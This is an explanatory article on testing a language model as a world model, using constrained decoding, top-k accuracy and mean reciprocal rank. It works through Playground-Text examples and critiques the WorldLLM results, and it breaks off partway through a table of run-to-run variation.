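# Testing a language model as a world model by constrained decoding of valid next states and top-k accuracy

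## What the test asks and the terms it needs

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to try out actions without taking them. A large language model can do the same job when the states and actions are text, but its output is hard to score because it assigns some probability to every possible sentence instead of giving one answer. To handle this, one test restricts the model to next states that could have followed, then counts how often the actual next state is among the few that the model ranks highest.

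Playground-Text is a small text game about growing plants and animals. In one step of the game, the player is carrying water and standing next to a potato seed. A baby cow, a baby rhinoceros, a pea seed and more water are also in the room. The player gives the water to the seed, and the game prints, "The objects transform into the potato." If a language model receives the description and the action but not that last line, what would count as predicting it?

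It might mean that the model produces the line itself when it writes freely. The scoring rule for this reading is exact match, which accepts a generated next state only if it is identical to the true one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of language models as world models, call it the primary measure for single steps. It works well when a state is a list of attributes that a program can check one by one. With prose, it rejects answers that have the right idea but different wording, such as "The seed grows into a potato."

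Or it might mean that the model gave the line a high probability, but it's unclear how high that would have to be. There are so many ways to say anything that even the model's best guess about what happens next can have a low probability.

Prediction in this test is comparative. The model should give the true line more probability than lines describing other things that could have happened in that room at that moment, such as the player walking over to the cow.

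### States, actions and transitions

A state is a description of the environment at one moment, and an action is something the player can do in it. A transition is one step of the environment and consists of a state, an action and the next state that followed. The true next state is the one the environment produced, even in a game with chance events, where the same action can lead to several outcomes.

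*From Word to World* (2025) describes a language model in this role as an implicit "next-state predictor". In that paper, the model also outputs a yes-or-no signal for whether the task has succeeded or ended, but the test needs only the next state.

A world model can be designed to write out the whole next state or only what changed. Li and colleagues find that full descriptions suit compact environments, while change-only descriptions suit web pages, where a click may alter a few elements on a page thousands of tokens long. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Web Agents with World Models* that most of the new page repeats the old one, so predicting all of it teaches a model little. Full descriptions also make scores less informative, because a model can give much of the correct text high probability by copying the old state. In the version of Playground-Text used here, the state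 describes the whole room but the next state reports only the change, which is why the potato line is six words long.

A valid next state is one that the environment's rules allow from the current state under at least one legal action, even if that is not the action just taken. For example, standing on the baby cow is a valid next state for our player, who could have walked there, even though giving water to a seed never leads to it.

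### Scoring a whole sentence

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score a complete next state, an experimenter puts the state and the action in the prompt, reads off the probability of each token in the sentence given everything before it, and multiplies:

P(next state | state, action) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

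Here m is the number of tokens in the sentence. If each word of the potato line is one token, the full stop is ignored, and the six probabilities are 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, the product is about 0.062. It is low mainly because of two words. "The" gets 0.5 because the line could still have begun with "You" and reported a move. "Potato" gets 0.2 because the model also gives probability to other things the seed could turn into. The words in between are close to boilerplate, so they get higher probabilities.

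Products of many small numbers soon become too small to handle comfortably, so in practice people add logarithms:

log P(next state | state, action) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ

When the scored sentence describes the true next state, this sum is that state's log-likelihood. With natural logarithms, the example gives −0.69 − 0.11 − 0.22 − 0.05 − 0.11 − 1.61 = −2.79. A value of zero would mean certainty, and an increase of 2.3 means the probability is ten times higher. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so longer sentences tend to score lower regardless of their merits, which matters when comparing sentences of different lengths.

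### How a probability can rise tenfold and change nothing

Suppose we score three valid next states before and after adding some advice about the game to the model's prompt. The scores are made up but not unusual.

| Candidate next state | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| The objects transform into the potato (true) | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| You are standing on the baby cow | 0.004 | 0.030 |
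| You are standing on the water | 0.020 | 0.150 |

The true next state has become ten times as probable, raising its log-likelihood from −6.91 to −4.61, but it still ranks last of three. Log-likelihood alone would show a large improvement, even though a program that relied on the model's top choice would still incorrectly record that the player had walked to the water.

All three lines can become more probable together because probabilities sum to 1 over every text the model could write, not just these three lines. Before the advice, the three lines had a combined probability of 0.025, and the rest went to sentences that the game would never print or that the table leaves out. Advice that mostly conveys the game's style of writing raises the probability of every sentence in that style, true or false. After the advice, the combined probability of the three lines is 0.190, but the true line's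 share of it has risen only from 4% to about 5%.

The reverse can also happen. If the true line's probability fell to 0.0008 while the other two fell to 0.0005 and 0.0002, the true line would rank first even though its log-likelihood had dropped.

In *WorldLLM*, Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) pointed out that although they had increased the likelihood of the next states they observed, this did not guarantee that those states had the highest likelihood among the possible ones. The ranking test is meant to check whether they do.

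A ranking also has a limitation, because it ignores the margin between candidates. A true state ranked first by 0.51 to 0.49 counts the same as one ranked first by 0.99 to 0.01. Log-likelihood keeps some of that information, so it is better to use the ranking alongside it than to replace it.

### Rank, top-k accuracy and mean reciprocal rank

The candidate set is the list of N next states that the model ranks. It includes the true next state, and every other member is a distractor. The rank r of the true next state is its position when the candidates are sorted from most to least probable, so r = 1 is best and r = N is worst.

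The test needs a rule for ranking the true state when other candidates have the same probability. A model that gives every candidate the same probability could otherwise get a perfect score or the worst possible score, depending on how ties are broken. The sensible convention is to rank the true state in the middle of the group it ties with.

Two scores turn the ranks into one number. Let n be the number of test transitions and r₁, r₂, …, rₙ the ranks of their true next states. Top-k accuracy, also known as hits at k, is the share of test transitions whose true next state is among the k candidates ranked highest:

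top-k accuracy = (number of transitions with rᵢ ≤ k) / n

Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of one divided by the rank:

MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ) / n

Suppose the correct next state ranks 1, 2, 4, 1 and 7 in five test transitions with seven candidates each. Top-1 accuracy is 2/5, or 40%. Top-3 accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.143)/5, or about 0.58.

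Both scores are common in link prediction, the task of filling in missing facts in a database of linked entities. Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019) used them in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* to evaluate world models that work on images. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) defines them with the same formulas.

Top-k accuracy measures only whether the true state is among the top k, so with k = 3 a true state ranked fourth counts the same as one ranked ninetieth. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) considers it less suitable for comparing models for that reason. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) changes with every rank, but most near the top. Falling from first to second place lowers a transition's score by 0.5, while falling from sixth to seventh lowers it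 by about 0.02. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) chose MRR over the plain average rank because of this greater sensitivity near the top. Ranking an impossible state first seriously harms a planner that samples from the world model.

### What guessing earns

The chance level is the average score a model with no knowledge would get by ranking the candidates at random. Neither score means much unless it is compared with this level.

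In a random ordering the true next state is equally likely to land in each of the N positions, so each has probability 1/N. For top-k accuracy, k of those positions count as a success. Adding up their probabilities gives

chance level of top-k accuracy = k/N

as long as k is no larger than N. If k equals N the test is empty. Top-3 accuracy on the three-candidate table above would be 100% for any model at all, including the one that puts the true state last.

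For MRR, position 1 earns 1, position 2 earns 1/2, and so on down to 1/N. Each has probability 1/N, so the average is

chance level of MRR = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / N

Averaging over many test transitions does not change either value. If N varies between transitions, the chance level for the whole test is the average of the transitions' chance levels.

| | N = 7 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy by chance | 14.3% | 1.0% |
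| Top-3 accuracy by chance | 42.9% | 3.0% |
| MRR by chance | 0.370 | 0.052 |

A top-3 accuracy of 43% is therefore worthless with seven candidates and fourteen times better than guessing with a hundred.

The maximum MRR is 1 for any number of candidates N, but the chance level drops from 0.370 at N = 7 to 0.275 at N = 11. Khan and colleagues, whose candidate sets range from 7 to 11, nevertheless describe MRR as invariant to the size of the set. Hoyt and colleagues list MRR and hits at k among the scores that do depend on size. However, their formula for the chance level of MRR, ln N/(N − 1), treats reciprocal ranks as if they could take any value between 1/N and 1, so it is too low for small sets, giving 0.324 instead of 0.370 for N = 7. The documentation for PyKEEN, a software library for link prediction, gives the exact sum on its *InverseHarmonicMeanRank* page.

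Hoyt and colleagues also propose a correction that makes scores from different set sizes easier to compare. It subtracts the chance level from the score and divides the result by one minus the chance level, so 0 means chance performance and 1 means perfect accuracy. A top-3 accuracy of 60% becomes 0.30 with seven candidates and 0.59 with a hundred.

No such formula corrects for how hard the distractors are, which depends on where they come from. Levy and colleagues applied the test to a language model in Playground-Text. They used constrained decoding, which generates text while blocking every token that cannot lead to an allowed sentence. Their candidates were the valid next states, and they reported top-3 accuracy.

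Other researchers fill the candidate set differently. Kipf and colleagues drew distractors from a store of recorded experience. Khan and colleagues altered the true next state to break the rules of the game, for instance by moving a character somewhere it could not have reached. For web pages, Chae and colleagues paired the true next page with a similar-looking one from the same browsing session. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) instead uses the page that a different action would have reached from the same starting point.

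The choice of candidates changes what a model needs to have learned. If the candidates are valid next states, a model can rank the potato line first just by distinguishing giving water from walking or picking something up. If they also include a distractor in which the potato seed turns into a carrot, which the rules forbid, the model must also have learned what grows from a potato seed.

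## How constrained decoding ranks the valid next states

Programmers mostly use constrained decoding to make a language model's output fit a required form, such as code that runs or a title that exists in a database. In this test the required form is a short list of sentences, and the experimenter wants to know which of them the model makes most probable. For one test transition, the procedure is:

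1. List the texts of all next states that are valid from the current state, including the true one.
2. Split each text into tokens and add the token that marks the end of a text.
3. Store the token sequences in a prefix tree.
4. Give the model the current state and the action as its prompt.
5. At each position, mask every token that would lead out of the tree, so that the model cannot generate it.
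6. Extend the permitted beginnings token by token with beam search, which keeps only the most probable ones.
7. Keep the k most probable complete texts.
8. Count a success towards top-k accuracy if the true next state is among them.

This way of searching a fixed list goes back to *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GENRE, a model trained to read a passage and generate the title of the Wikipedia article it refers to. A prefix tree of some 600 MB held the roughly 6 million titles. In tests on ambiguous names, which used a shorter list of candidates for each name, removing the constraint lowered GENRE's average score from 88.8 to 79.6 out of 100, so a fair part of its accuracy came from the list.

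### The list depends on the state alone

The list of valid next states is easy to build in Playground-Text. Levy and colleagues explain that the player can go to any object in the room, pick up the object they are standing on, or release what they are carrying if that would transform something. The game blocks everything else. In the room with the potato seed, the player can walk to the baby cow, the baby rhinoceros, the pea seed, a potato seed or some water. They can also pick up the potato seed or give it the water, so there are seven valid next states. The room has two potato seeds and two portions of water, but walking to either seed prints the same line, as does walking to either portion of water, so the list includes each line once.

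For a game with more complicated rules, the experimenter can try each legal action on a fresh copy of the current game state and collect the results.

Playground-Text is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. If the list were limited to what could follow from giving the water to the seed, it would contain only the potato line. Every model would then score 100%, because the true next state would be the only candidate. The list therefore has to be built without using the action just taken, which appears only in the prompt.

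A model whose ranking does not depend on the action puts the seven lines in the same order whatever the player does. If the test set includes each of the seven outcomes once, exactly k of them fall in the top k, so the accuracy is k/7, which is the chance level. A score above chance on a balanced test set therefore means that the ranking responds to the action. This may not hold if the test set is unbalanced, because a model that always favours the most common kind of outcome can score above chance without using the action.

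In a game with chance events, a list that depends on the action can have more than one item and still be worth ranking.

### The prefix tree

A prefix tree, or trie, stores texts so that those with the same beginning share it. This is the tree for the seven lines, leaving out the punctuation and writing stretches without a branch on one line:

```
You are standing on the
    baby
        cow
        rhinoceros
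    pea seed
    potato seed
    water
In your inventory there are the water and the potato seed
The objects transform into the potato
```

At the start, the tree permits only "You", "In" and "The". After "You are standing on the", it permits "baby", "pea", "potato" and "water". The model may give some probability to "carrot" there, but the room has no carrot, so the program masks the word. It masks a token by setting its log-probability to minus infinity, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains.

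The tree must mark where a text can end. If the room also had a grown potato, "You are standing on the potato" would be both a complete line and the beginning of the line about the potato seed. The tree must also use the model's own tokens, or the program will mask the wrong ones. For this reason, *FlashTrie* (2026), which describes a fast search of this kind, splits Wikipedia titles with the tokenizer of the model under test.

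Masking requires the model's probability for every possible next token. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that this rules out models whose owners do not provide those probabilities.

### Beam search can lose the best candidate

Beam search keeps only b unfinished texts at a time, where b is the beam width. At each position, the program extends every text it has kept by every token the tree permits, adds the new token's log-probability to that text's running total, and keeps the b texts with the highest totals. A beam of width 1 follows the most probable permitted token each time. The width must be at least k, because the search cannot return more texts than it keeps.

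De Cao and colleagues used beam search because scoring 6 million titles for every passage would have taken too much computation. The amount of computation in a beam search depends on its width and the length of the texts, and hardly at all on how many texts are in the tree. Their searches typically needed about ten beams and six tokens per title.

However, a discarded beginning never comes back, even if it leads to the best complete text. Suppose the model gives these probabilities in the potato room (the numbers are invented):

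| First word | Its probability | Most probable line beginning with it | Probability of the whole line |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.55 | You are standing on the water | 0.09 |
| In | 0.25 | In your inventory, there are the water and the potato seed | 0.05 |
| The | 0.15 | The objects transform into the potato | 0.12 |

The potato line is the most probable of the seven, but a beam search of width 2 discards it after one word because "You" and "In" are both more probable than "The". Five of the seven lines begin with "You", so its probability includes that of all five, although none of them is very probable by itself.

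*Lost in Decoding?* (2026), a study of search engines that generate document identifiers, calls this failure prefix pruning. More computation does not always prevent it. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) constructs a case in which the probability of losing the best text stays the same no matter how many samples the search draws.

A better model would not necessarily help either. In *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that even when a model's probabilities are exactly right, beam search can find the top item and still miss many of the others in the top k. This happens when there are a few strong items and many weak ones, because a branch full of weak items can have more total probability than a branch with one good item. Their proof is for very large vocabularies, so it does not establish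 how often the problem would arise with seven candidates, but it is a reason to worry more about top-3 accuracy than about top-1.

Pruning can also inflate a score. If the true state ranks fourth and the beam discards one of the three candidates above it, the true state moves into the top three.

The wording of the candidates affects which ones a narrow beam drops. Levy and colleagues wrote a second version of the game in which "You are standing on the water" becomes "The water is beneath you" and the potato line becomes "The potato results from combining the objects." Every line now begins with "The" and the name of an object. A narrow beam has to choose between objects before any word describes what happened to them, so it may drop different candidates even though the states and actions are the same.

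### Scoring every candidate

Seven candidates are few enough to score individually, without a search. The experimenter can append each line to the prompt, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens as described earlier, and sort the seven totals. If each word is one token, that means scoring 51 tokens. Even a hundred candidates of ten tokens each total only a thousand tokens, about one or two pages of text.

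Full scoring is exact because the program computes the total score of every candidate. It also ranks every candidate, including the true state when it falls near the bottom. That rank is required to calculate mean reciprocal rank, and a narrow beam search cannot provide it if the search has discarded the true state.

Beam search gives the same ranking as full scoring if the beam is at least as wide as the list of valid next states, the program uses the model's unaltered probabilities, and it lets every text finish. A list of N texts has at most N different beginnings of any given length, so a beam that wide never discards one.

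### Why rescaling after each mask changes the ranking

After a program masks some tokens, the probabilities of the remaining ones no longer add up to 1. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes the standard approach, which is to renormalise at each position by dividing the remaining probabilities by their total. This makes sense if the program will draw the next token at random, but it can rank the candidate next states in the wrong order.

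Suppose there are two candidates, A and B. The model gives A's first token a probability of 0.30 and B's 0.20, and the other 0.50 goes to invalid tokens. Given their first tokens, the rest of A has a probability of 0.10 and the rest of B has 0.90.

| | First token | Remainder | Model's own probability | After renormalising at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

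B is six times as likely as A under the model's own probabilities. Renormalising the first token gives 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 for A and 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 for B. After that, the tree permits only one way to continue each text, so renormalising raises the probability of each remainder to 1. The final scores are therefore 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, so A ranks above B.

The general formula is

renormalised score = P(text) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₘ)

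where Zᵢ is the total probability of the tokens permitted at position i of that text. If we treat each remainder as a single position, A's score is 0.03/(0.50 × 0.10) and B's is 0.18/(0.50 × 0.90). The two texts have different divisors, which is how their order can change. Renormalising once, over the complete texts, is harmless because the divisor is the same for both. Here it is 0.21, which gives A 0.14 and B 0.86.

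In the potato room, renormalising would discard the model's prediction for the most informative word. After "The objects transform into the", the tree allows only "potato", so renormalising sets its probability to 1, whatever it was before. A model that gave most of its probability to "carrot" would get the same score for this word as one that correctly gave it to "potato".

### Evidence from grammar-constrained generation

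Much of the research on this distortion concerns grammars, which are sets of rules for forming valid texts. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked the model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1. Without a constraint, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1. The share ending in 1 fell to 30%. Mixtral began with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only 00000.

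In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) work through the same grammar for a model that makes all strings equally probable. Each of the 17 valid strings should get a probability of 1/17, but masking with renormalisation gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

The same thing happens with real code. In *AdapTrack*, Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues (2025) had a model complete a program that needed the rank of a matrix. The model gave 57.44% probability to a function name that the installed version of the software no longer accepted, 19.21% to the correct replacement, and 0.20% to an unrelated function that raises a matrix to a power. Under constrained decoding, the power function rose to 57.70% and the correct one only to 20.12%. The power function's name began the same way as the forbidden one, so it received nearly all of that name's probability.

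Drawing more samples does not remove the distortion. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) found that on a task of writing database tests, the samples got no closer to the correct distribution as their number grew.

One correction, Park and colleagues' ASAp, records how much probability each beginning loses to invalid continuations and adjusts later samples accordingly. It eventually converges on the correct distribution, but on some tasks it had barely improved after 2,000 samples. On the database task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the correct distribution than samples from plain masking. Their own method repeatedly rewrites part of a valid text and uses the model's probability for the whole text to decide whether to keep the change.

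Özgü and colleagues instead train a small predictor to estimate how likely each partial text is to become valid. Across 14 grammars, the predictor brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution at nearly the speed of plain masking, but it did worse than plain masking on one of their four database queries. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself to suit the grammar, and reports an average gain of 9.8 points when the model then picks the most probable permitted token.

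Constrained decoding is unnecessary for a short list of next states, because it is designed for grammars that allow far too many texts to score one by one, as most do. An experimenter who has the whole list can use the model's original log-probabilities and avoid the problem with renormalising. De Cao and colleagues used the original log-probabilities even with their 6 million titles, masking them without renormalising, and found that this worked better than renormalising.

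*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that renormalising causes little distortion when the model already gives most of its probability to valid continuations. A model that has never seen the game's style of writing gives them much less probability. So when comparing a model with and without advice about the game, renormalising would probably distort the score without advice more, and some of the apparent effect of the advice could come from the decoding.

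### Long and short candidates

Full scoring still compares texts of different lengths, and it tends to favour the shorter ones. For example, the potato line has six words, and the line for picking up the potato seed has eleven.

A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, but this favours long texts full of predictable words. For example, if the six words of the potato line have their original probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, rather than those in the beam search example, the line's log-probability is −2.79. If the model gives "In" a probability of 0.05 and each of the other ten words in the inventory line 0.97, that line's log-probability is −3.30. Dividing by the number of words gives −0.46 for the potato line and −0.30 for the inventory line, so normalisation ranks the inventory line higher even though it is less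 probable.

| | Tokens | Log-probability | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objects transform into the potato | 6 | −2.79 | −0.47 |
| In your inventory, there are the water and the potato seed | 11 | −3.30 | −0.30 |

The potato line has the better total score, but the inventory line has the better average because the ten probable words after its one improbable word dilute that word's effect. The improbable word matters because it commits the text to the player having picked something up.

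The total is the better default here because it measures the probability the model assigns to each line the game could print. The average is a useful check, because if two models swap ranks when the experimenter switches from the total to the average, the difference between them depends partly on sentence length.

Short texts finish first in beam search, so a program that stops as soon as it has k complete texts may never reach the end of the inventory line.

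### Several wordings of one state

The game has one line for the potato growing, but a language model splits its probability among many wordings of the same event. Holtzman et al. (2021) called this surface form competition.

Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.6 to all the sentences that say the seed grows into a potato, and 0.3 to all those that say the player walks to the water. The game's exact line for growth gets a tenth of the first total, so it scores 0.06, and the rest goes to other wordings such as "The seed grows into a potato." The game's line for walking gets half of the second total, so it scores 0.15. Walking therefore ranks first, even though the model gives growth twice the probability.

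The constraint doesn't solve this, because it blocks the other wordings without transferring their probability to the line that means the same thing. Advice that teaches the model how the game describes growth could therefore improve the ranking without teaching it anything about what makes plants grow.

When the competing wordings of a state are all on the list, the experimenter should add their probabilities and rank the totals. Suppose two wordings of the true state have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.05, and a distractor has 0.08. Each wording ranks below the distractor, but their total of 0.11 ranks above it. This is another reason to score every candidate, since a narrow beam may have discarded one of the wordings. GENRE's multilingual successor had a similar problem. *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (2024) explains that one entity there can have names in several languages,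 and that the developers changed the scoring formula to handle them.

### What a report of the test must state

Two teams could run this test on the same model and the same transitions and get different scores. To make a result reproducible, a report needs to give:

- how the experimenter built the list, whether it depends on the state alone, and how many candidates each transition has
- the prompt and the exact candidate texts, including punctuation and the token that ends them
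- whether the program scored every candidate or used beam search, with the beam width and the rule for stopping
- whether it renormalised after masking
- whether it divided the scores by length
- how it handled duplicate lines and different wordings of the same state
- the value of k and the rule for ties

In their description of the test, Levy and colleagues do not mention the beam width, renormalisation or a length rule.

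## The WorldLLM test: top-3 accuracy in a text game

WorldLLM is a system for improving a language model's predictions about a game by adding text to its prompt, without retraining it. Levy and colleagues used constrained decoding and top-3 accuracy to check whether the added text helped the model pick out the true next state. The system has three parts:

- The Statistician is the world model. Its prompt contains the current state, the action and a list of hypotheses about how the game works.
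- The Scientist is a second language model, which writes those hypotheses in plain English.
- The Experimenter is a program that plays the game and collects transitions for the Scientist to explain.

The Statistician and the Scientist are both Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, quantised to 4 bits. Quantising stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory.

A run has 400 rounds. In each, the Experimenter collects 150 transitions and the Scientist proposes five sets of hypotheses, one after another. The Scientist's prompt includes the current hypotheses and the transitions they predicted worst. To score a proposal, the system puts it in the Statistician's prompt and adds up the log-likelihoods of the 150 true next states. A proposal that raises the total replaces the current set. One that lowers it by d replaces the current set with probability e^−d, which is 37% for a drop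 of 1 and under 1% for a drop of 5. This rule is the Metropolis algorithm, and occasionally accepting a worse proposal helps the search leave a mediocre set of hypotheses. The system accepts about 20% of proposals early in a run and about 2% later.

In this loop, the system selects hypotheses for likelihood alone and never compares the true next state with the other states that could have followed, so any gain in top-3 accuracy is a by-product.

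Levy and colleagues compared seven Experimenters. The first four in this table follow scripts. The other three learn from rewards.

| Experimenter | What it collects |
|---|---|
| O-Random | Whatever random actions produce |
| O-Ideal | Each type of transition in the same proportion as in the test set |
| O-Curriculum | Plant growing for the first third of the run, then small animals, then small and large ones |
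| O-Hardest | Small and then large animals growing, throughout the run |
| RL-LogP | Transitions to which the Statistician gives a low probability |
| RL-ALP | Transitions whose log-likelihood changed most when the hypotheses last changed |
| RL-ALPEXP | The same, with the changes averaged within each type of transition |

Some Experimenters have an advantage. O-Ideal uses the test set's proportions, and RL-ALPEXP uses the same six types that Levy and colleagues later report scores for. The learned Experimenters also play 3,600 transitions per round, although the Scientist gets only the last 150.

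### The game and the test set

*SAC-GLAM* (Gaven, Romac and colleagues, 2024) used Playground-Text to train language models to follow instructions such as "Grow green mouse then grow blue rose". Its rooms held six objects, which could include furniture and food, and animals grew when given either food or water.

Under Levy and colleagues' modified rules, water turns a seed into a plant. A baby pig, cow or sheep needs one plant to become an adult, and a baby elephant, giraffe or rhinoceros needs two. The player can carry two objects at once. Before the player picked up any water, the room with the potato seed held three portions of water, three seeds, a baby cow and a baby rhinoceros, exactly enough to grow both animals. Growing the rhinoceros takes about a dozen actions in the right order, so random play seldom succeeds.

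The changes that the model has to predict come in six types:

| Type | What the player does | Example of the line the game prints | Test transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Walks to an object | You are standing on the water | 120 |
| Holding 1 | Picks up one object | In your inventory, there is the water | 20 |
| Holding 2 | Picks up a second object | In your inventory, there are the water and the potato seed | 7 |
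| Grow plant | Gives water to a seed | The objects transform into the potato | 12 |
| Grow small herbivore | Gives a plant to a small baby animal | The objects transform into the cow | 6 |
| Grow large herbivore | Gives two plants to a large baby animal | The objects transform into the rhinoceros | 3 |

That makes 168 test transitions, 71% of which are Standing.

The Statistician's prompt always explains that releasing one object on another can transform them into something new. Even without hypotheses, then, the model has some notice that things can grow. It has no example of how the game reports it. (The prompt also lists "porato" seeds and calls the sheep a "ship", though the example states spell the potato correctly.)

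### Top-3 accuracy with and without hypotheses

These are the mean scores over eight runs with different random seeds. The last row is the baseline.

| | Standing | Holding 1 | Holding 2 | Grow plant | Grow small | Grow large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-Random | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| O-Ideal | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| O-Curriculum | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
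| O-Hardest | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| RL-ALPEXP | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RL-LogP | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| RL-ALP | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No hypotheses | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The clearest gain is in growing plants, where O-Ideal's hypotheses raise the score from 0.00 to 0.94. Each Experimenter's hypotheses also bring the Standing score to 1.00.

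Levy and colleagues conclude that the hypotheses improve performance significantly, but they report no significance test, and performance did not improve on every transition type. On Holding 1, the model had perfect accuracy without hypotheses, and adding them lowered its accuracy with all seven Experimenters. It fell to 0.20 with RL-ALP, which ended up collecting almost only Standing transitions.

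The hypotheses suggest where some of these differences come from. Levy and colleagues print one accepted set each for O-Ideal, O-Curriculum and RL-LogP. RL-LogP's set is a list of actions and results from the game, and the line for holding two portions of water appears in it twice. The other two sets contain no Holding 2 line, and those two Experimenters score 0.00 on that type. O-Ideal's set includes a beet turning a baby cow into a cow. RL-LogP's set breaks off before any animal appears, and RL-LogP scores only 0.02 on small herbivores. Three samples from 24 runs can't settle much, but they are what one would expect if the model mostly copies the form of lines in its prompt.

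O-Curriculum's set reads more like a list of rules, some of which are wrong. In one, water turns an "animal's seed" into an animal, and others mention bears and wolves, which are not in the game. Yet O-Curriculum has the highest mean score on both kinds of herbivore. If that set is typical, hypotheses can improve the ranking without being true, perhaps because they raise the probability of starting with "The objects transform into".

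A useful control would be to skip the Scientist and paste a few real transitions into the prompt. In *From Word to World*, three examples raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, from 56.83% to 73.08% on SciWorld, a text game about science experiments. Levy and colleagues report no such comparison for Phi-3-mini, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from writing hypotheses and how much from the examples inside them.

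### How many candidates the model had to rank

Besides the decoding settings, Levy and colleagues leave out the size of the candidate set and their reason for choosing k = 3. The first version of their paper, from June 2025, has the same description of the test and the same scores as the current one. Anyone repeating the test can look for the missing settings in the code they released.

The rules of the game do allow a reconstruction. When the player stands on the potato seed holding water, there are seven valid next states, as counted earlier, so the chance level of top-3 accuracy is 3/7, or 43%. The same count for other moments in that room gives the following, assuming that the player takes the shortest route to each one:

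| Moment | Valid next states | Chance level of top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed, standing on water or a seed | 6 | 50% |
| Just after picking up the first water | 5 | 60% |
| Holding water, standing on more water | 6 | 50% |
| Holding water, standing on a potato seed | 7 | 43% |
| Holding a potato, standing on the baby cow | 6 or 7 | 43–50% |
| Holding two plants, standing on the baby rhinoceros | 4 or 5 | 60–75% |

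The table gives ranges because it is unclear from the game's description whether the player can walk to the object they are already standing on. The last row has the fewest candidates because the player has used up two seeds and two portions of water and has no free hand to pick anything up.

None of these counts comes from Levy and colleagues, and rooms with more objects would have more candidates. The counts can be partly checked against the score for large herbivores. If the player had already grown the cow, all the seeds and water would be gone by the time the rhinoceros was ready to eat, leaving only two or three valid next states. Any model would then score 100% in an exact top-3 test. The model without hypotheses scored 0.00 on large herbivores, so either the test set excludes such moments or the real candidate sets are larger than in this reconstruction.

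### Why a score of zero is worse than guessing

Without hypotheses, the model missed all 28 test transitions in which something grew or the player picked up a second object. If it had ordered the candidates randomly, it would have had a 43% chance of success on each transition, and the probability of missing all 28 would have been (4/7)²⁸, or about one in six million. It would have missed all 12 plant transitions in about one of every 800 tests.

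So the zeros are not what plain ignorance would produce. Something must have pushed the true next state down the ranking every time.

Length is an unlikely cause for the plants, because the potato line has six words and none of its six competitors is shorter. Length is a better explanation for Holding 2, whose line has eleven words. A narrow beam could also have dropped some true next states before the search completed them.

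Copying from the prompt may explain more. "You go to the water" names the object that appears in "You are standing on the water", which would help with Standing. When the player's hands are empty, the state ends with "In your inventory, there is nothing", so most of the Holding 1 line is already in the prompt. The growth lines have no such help. "You give the water" also names water, but the line that repeats the word is the one for walking to the water, which is wrong. Holding 2 may be harder because the state contains "there is the water", while the correct next state needs "there are". This is conjecture, but an experimenter could test it by changing the verbs and nouns in the actions while keeping the rules of the game.

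The scores with hypotheses also look different when compared with chance. On growing plants, O-Ideal, O-Curriculum and RL-LogP score 0.74 or more, well above the chance level of 43%. On large herbivores, the best score, O-Curriculum's 0.54, is up from zero but still below the 60–75% that random ordering would give if the reconstruction is right. The best score on Holding 2, 0.34, is also below its chance level of 43–50%. On small herbivores, O-Curriculum's 0.60 is above chance, but only by about its standard error of 0.15. The hypotheses did change the ranking, but for the harder types they seem to have removed part of a bias against the true next state without teaching the model to predict it.

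The zeros don't mean that the task is beyond Phi-3-mini, because a fine-tuned copy of it scored 1.00 on every type.

### Three test items and eight runs

The means hide large differences between runs. These are the standard deviations across the eight runs:

| | Holding 1 | Holding 2 | Grow plant | Grow small | Grow large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-Random | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
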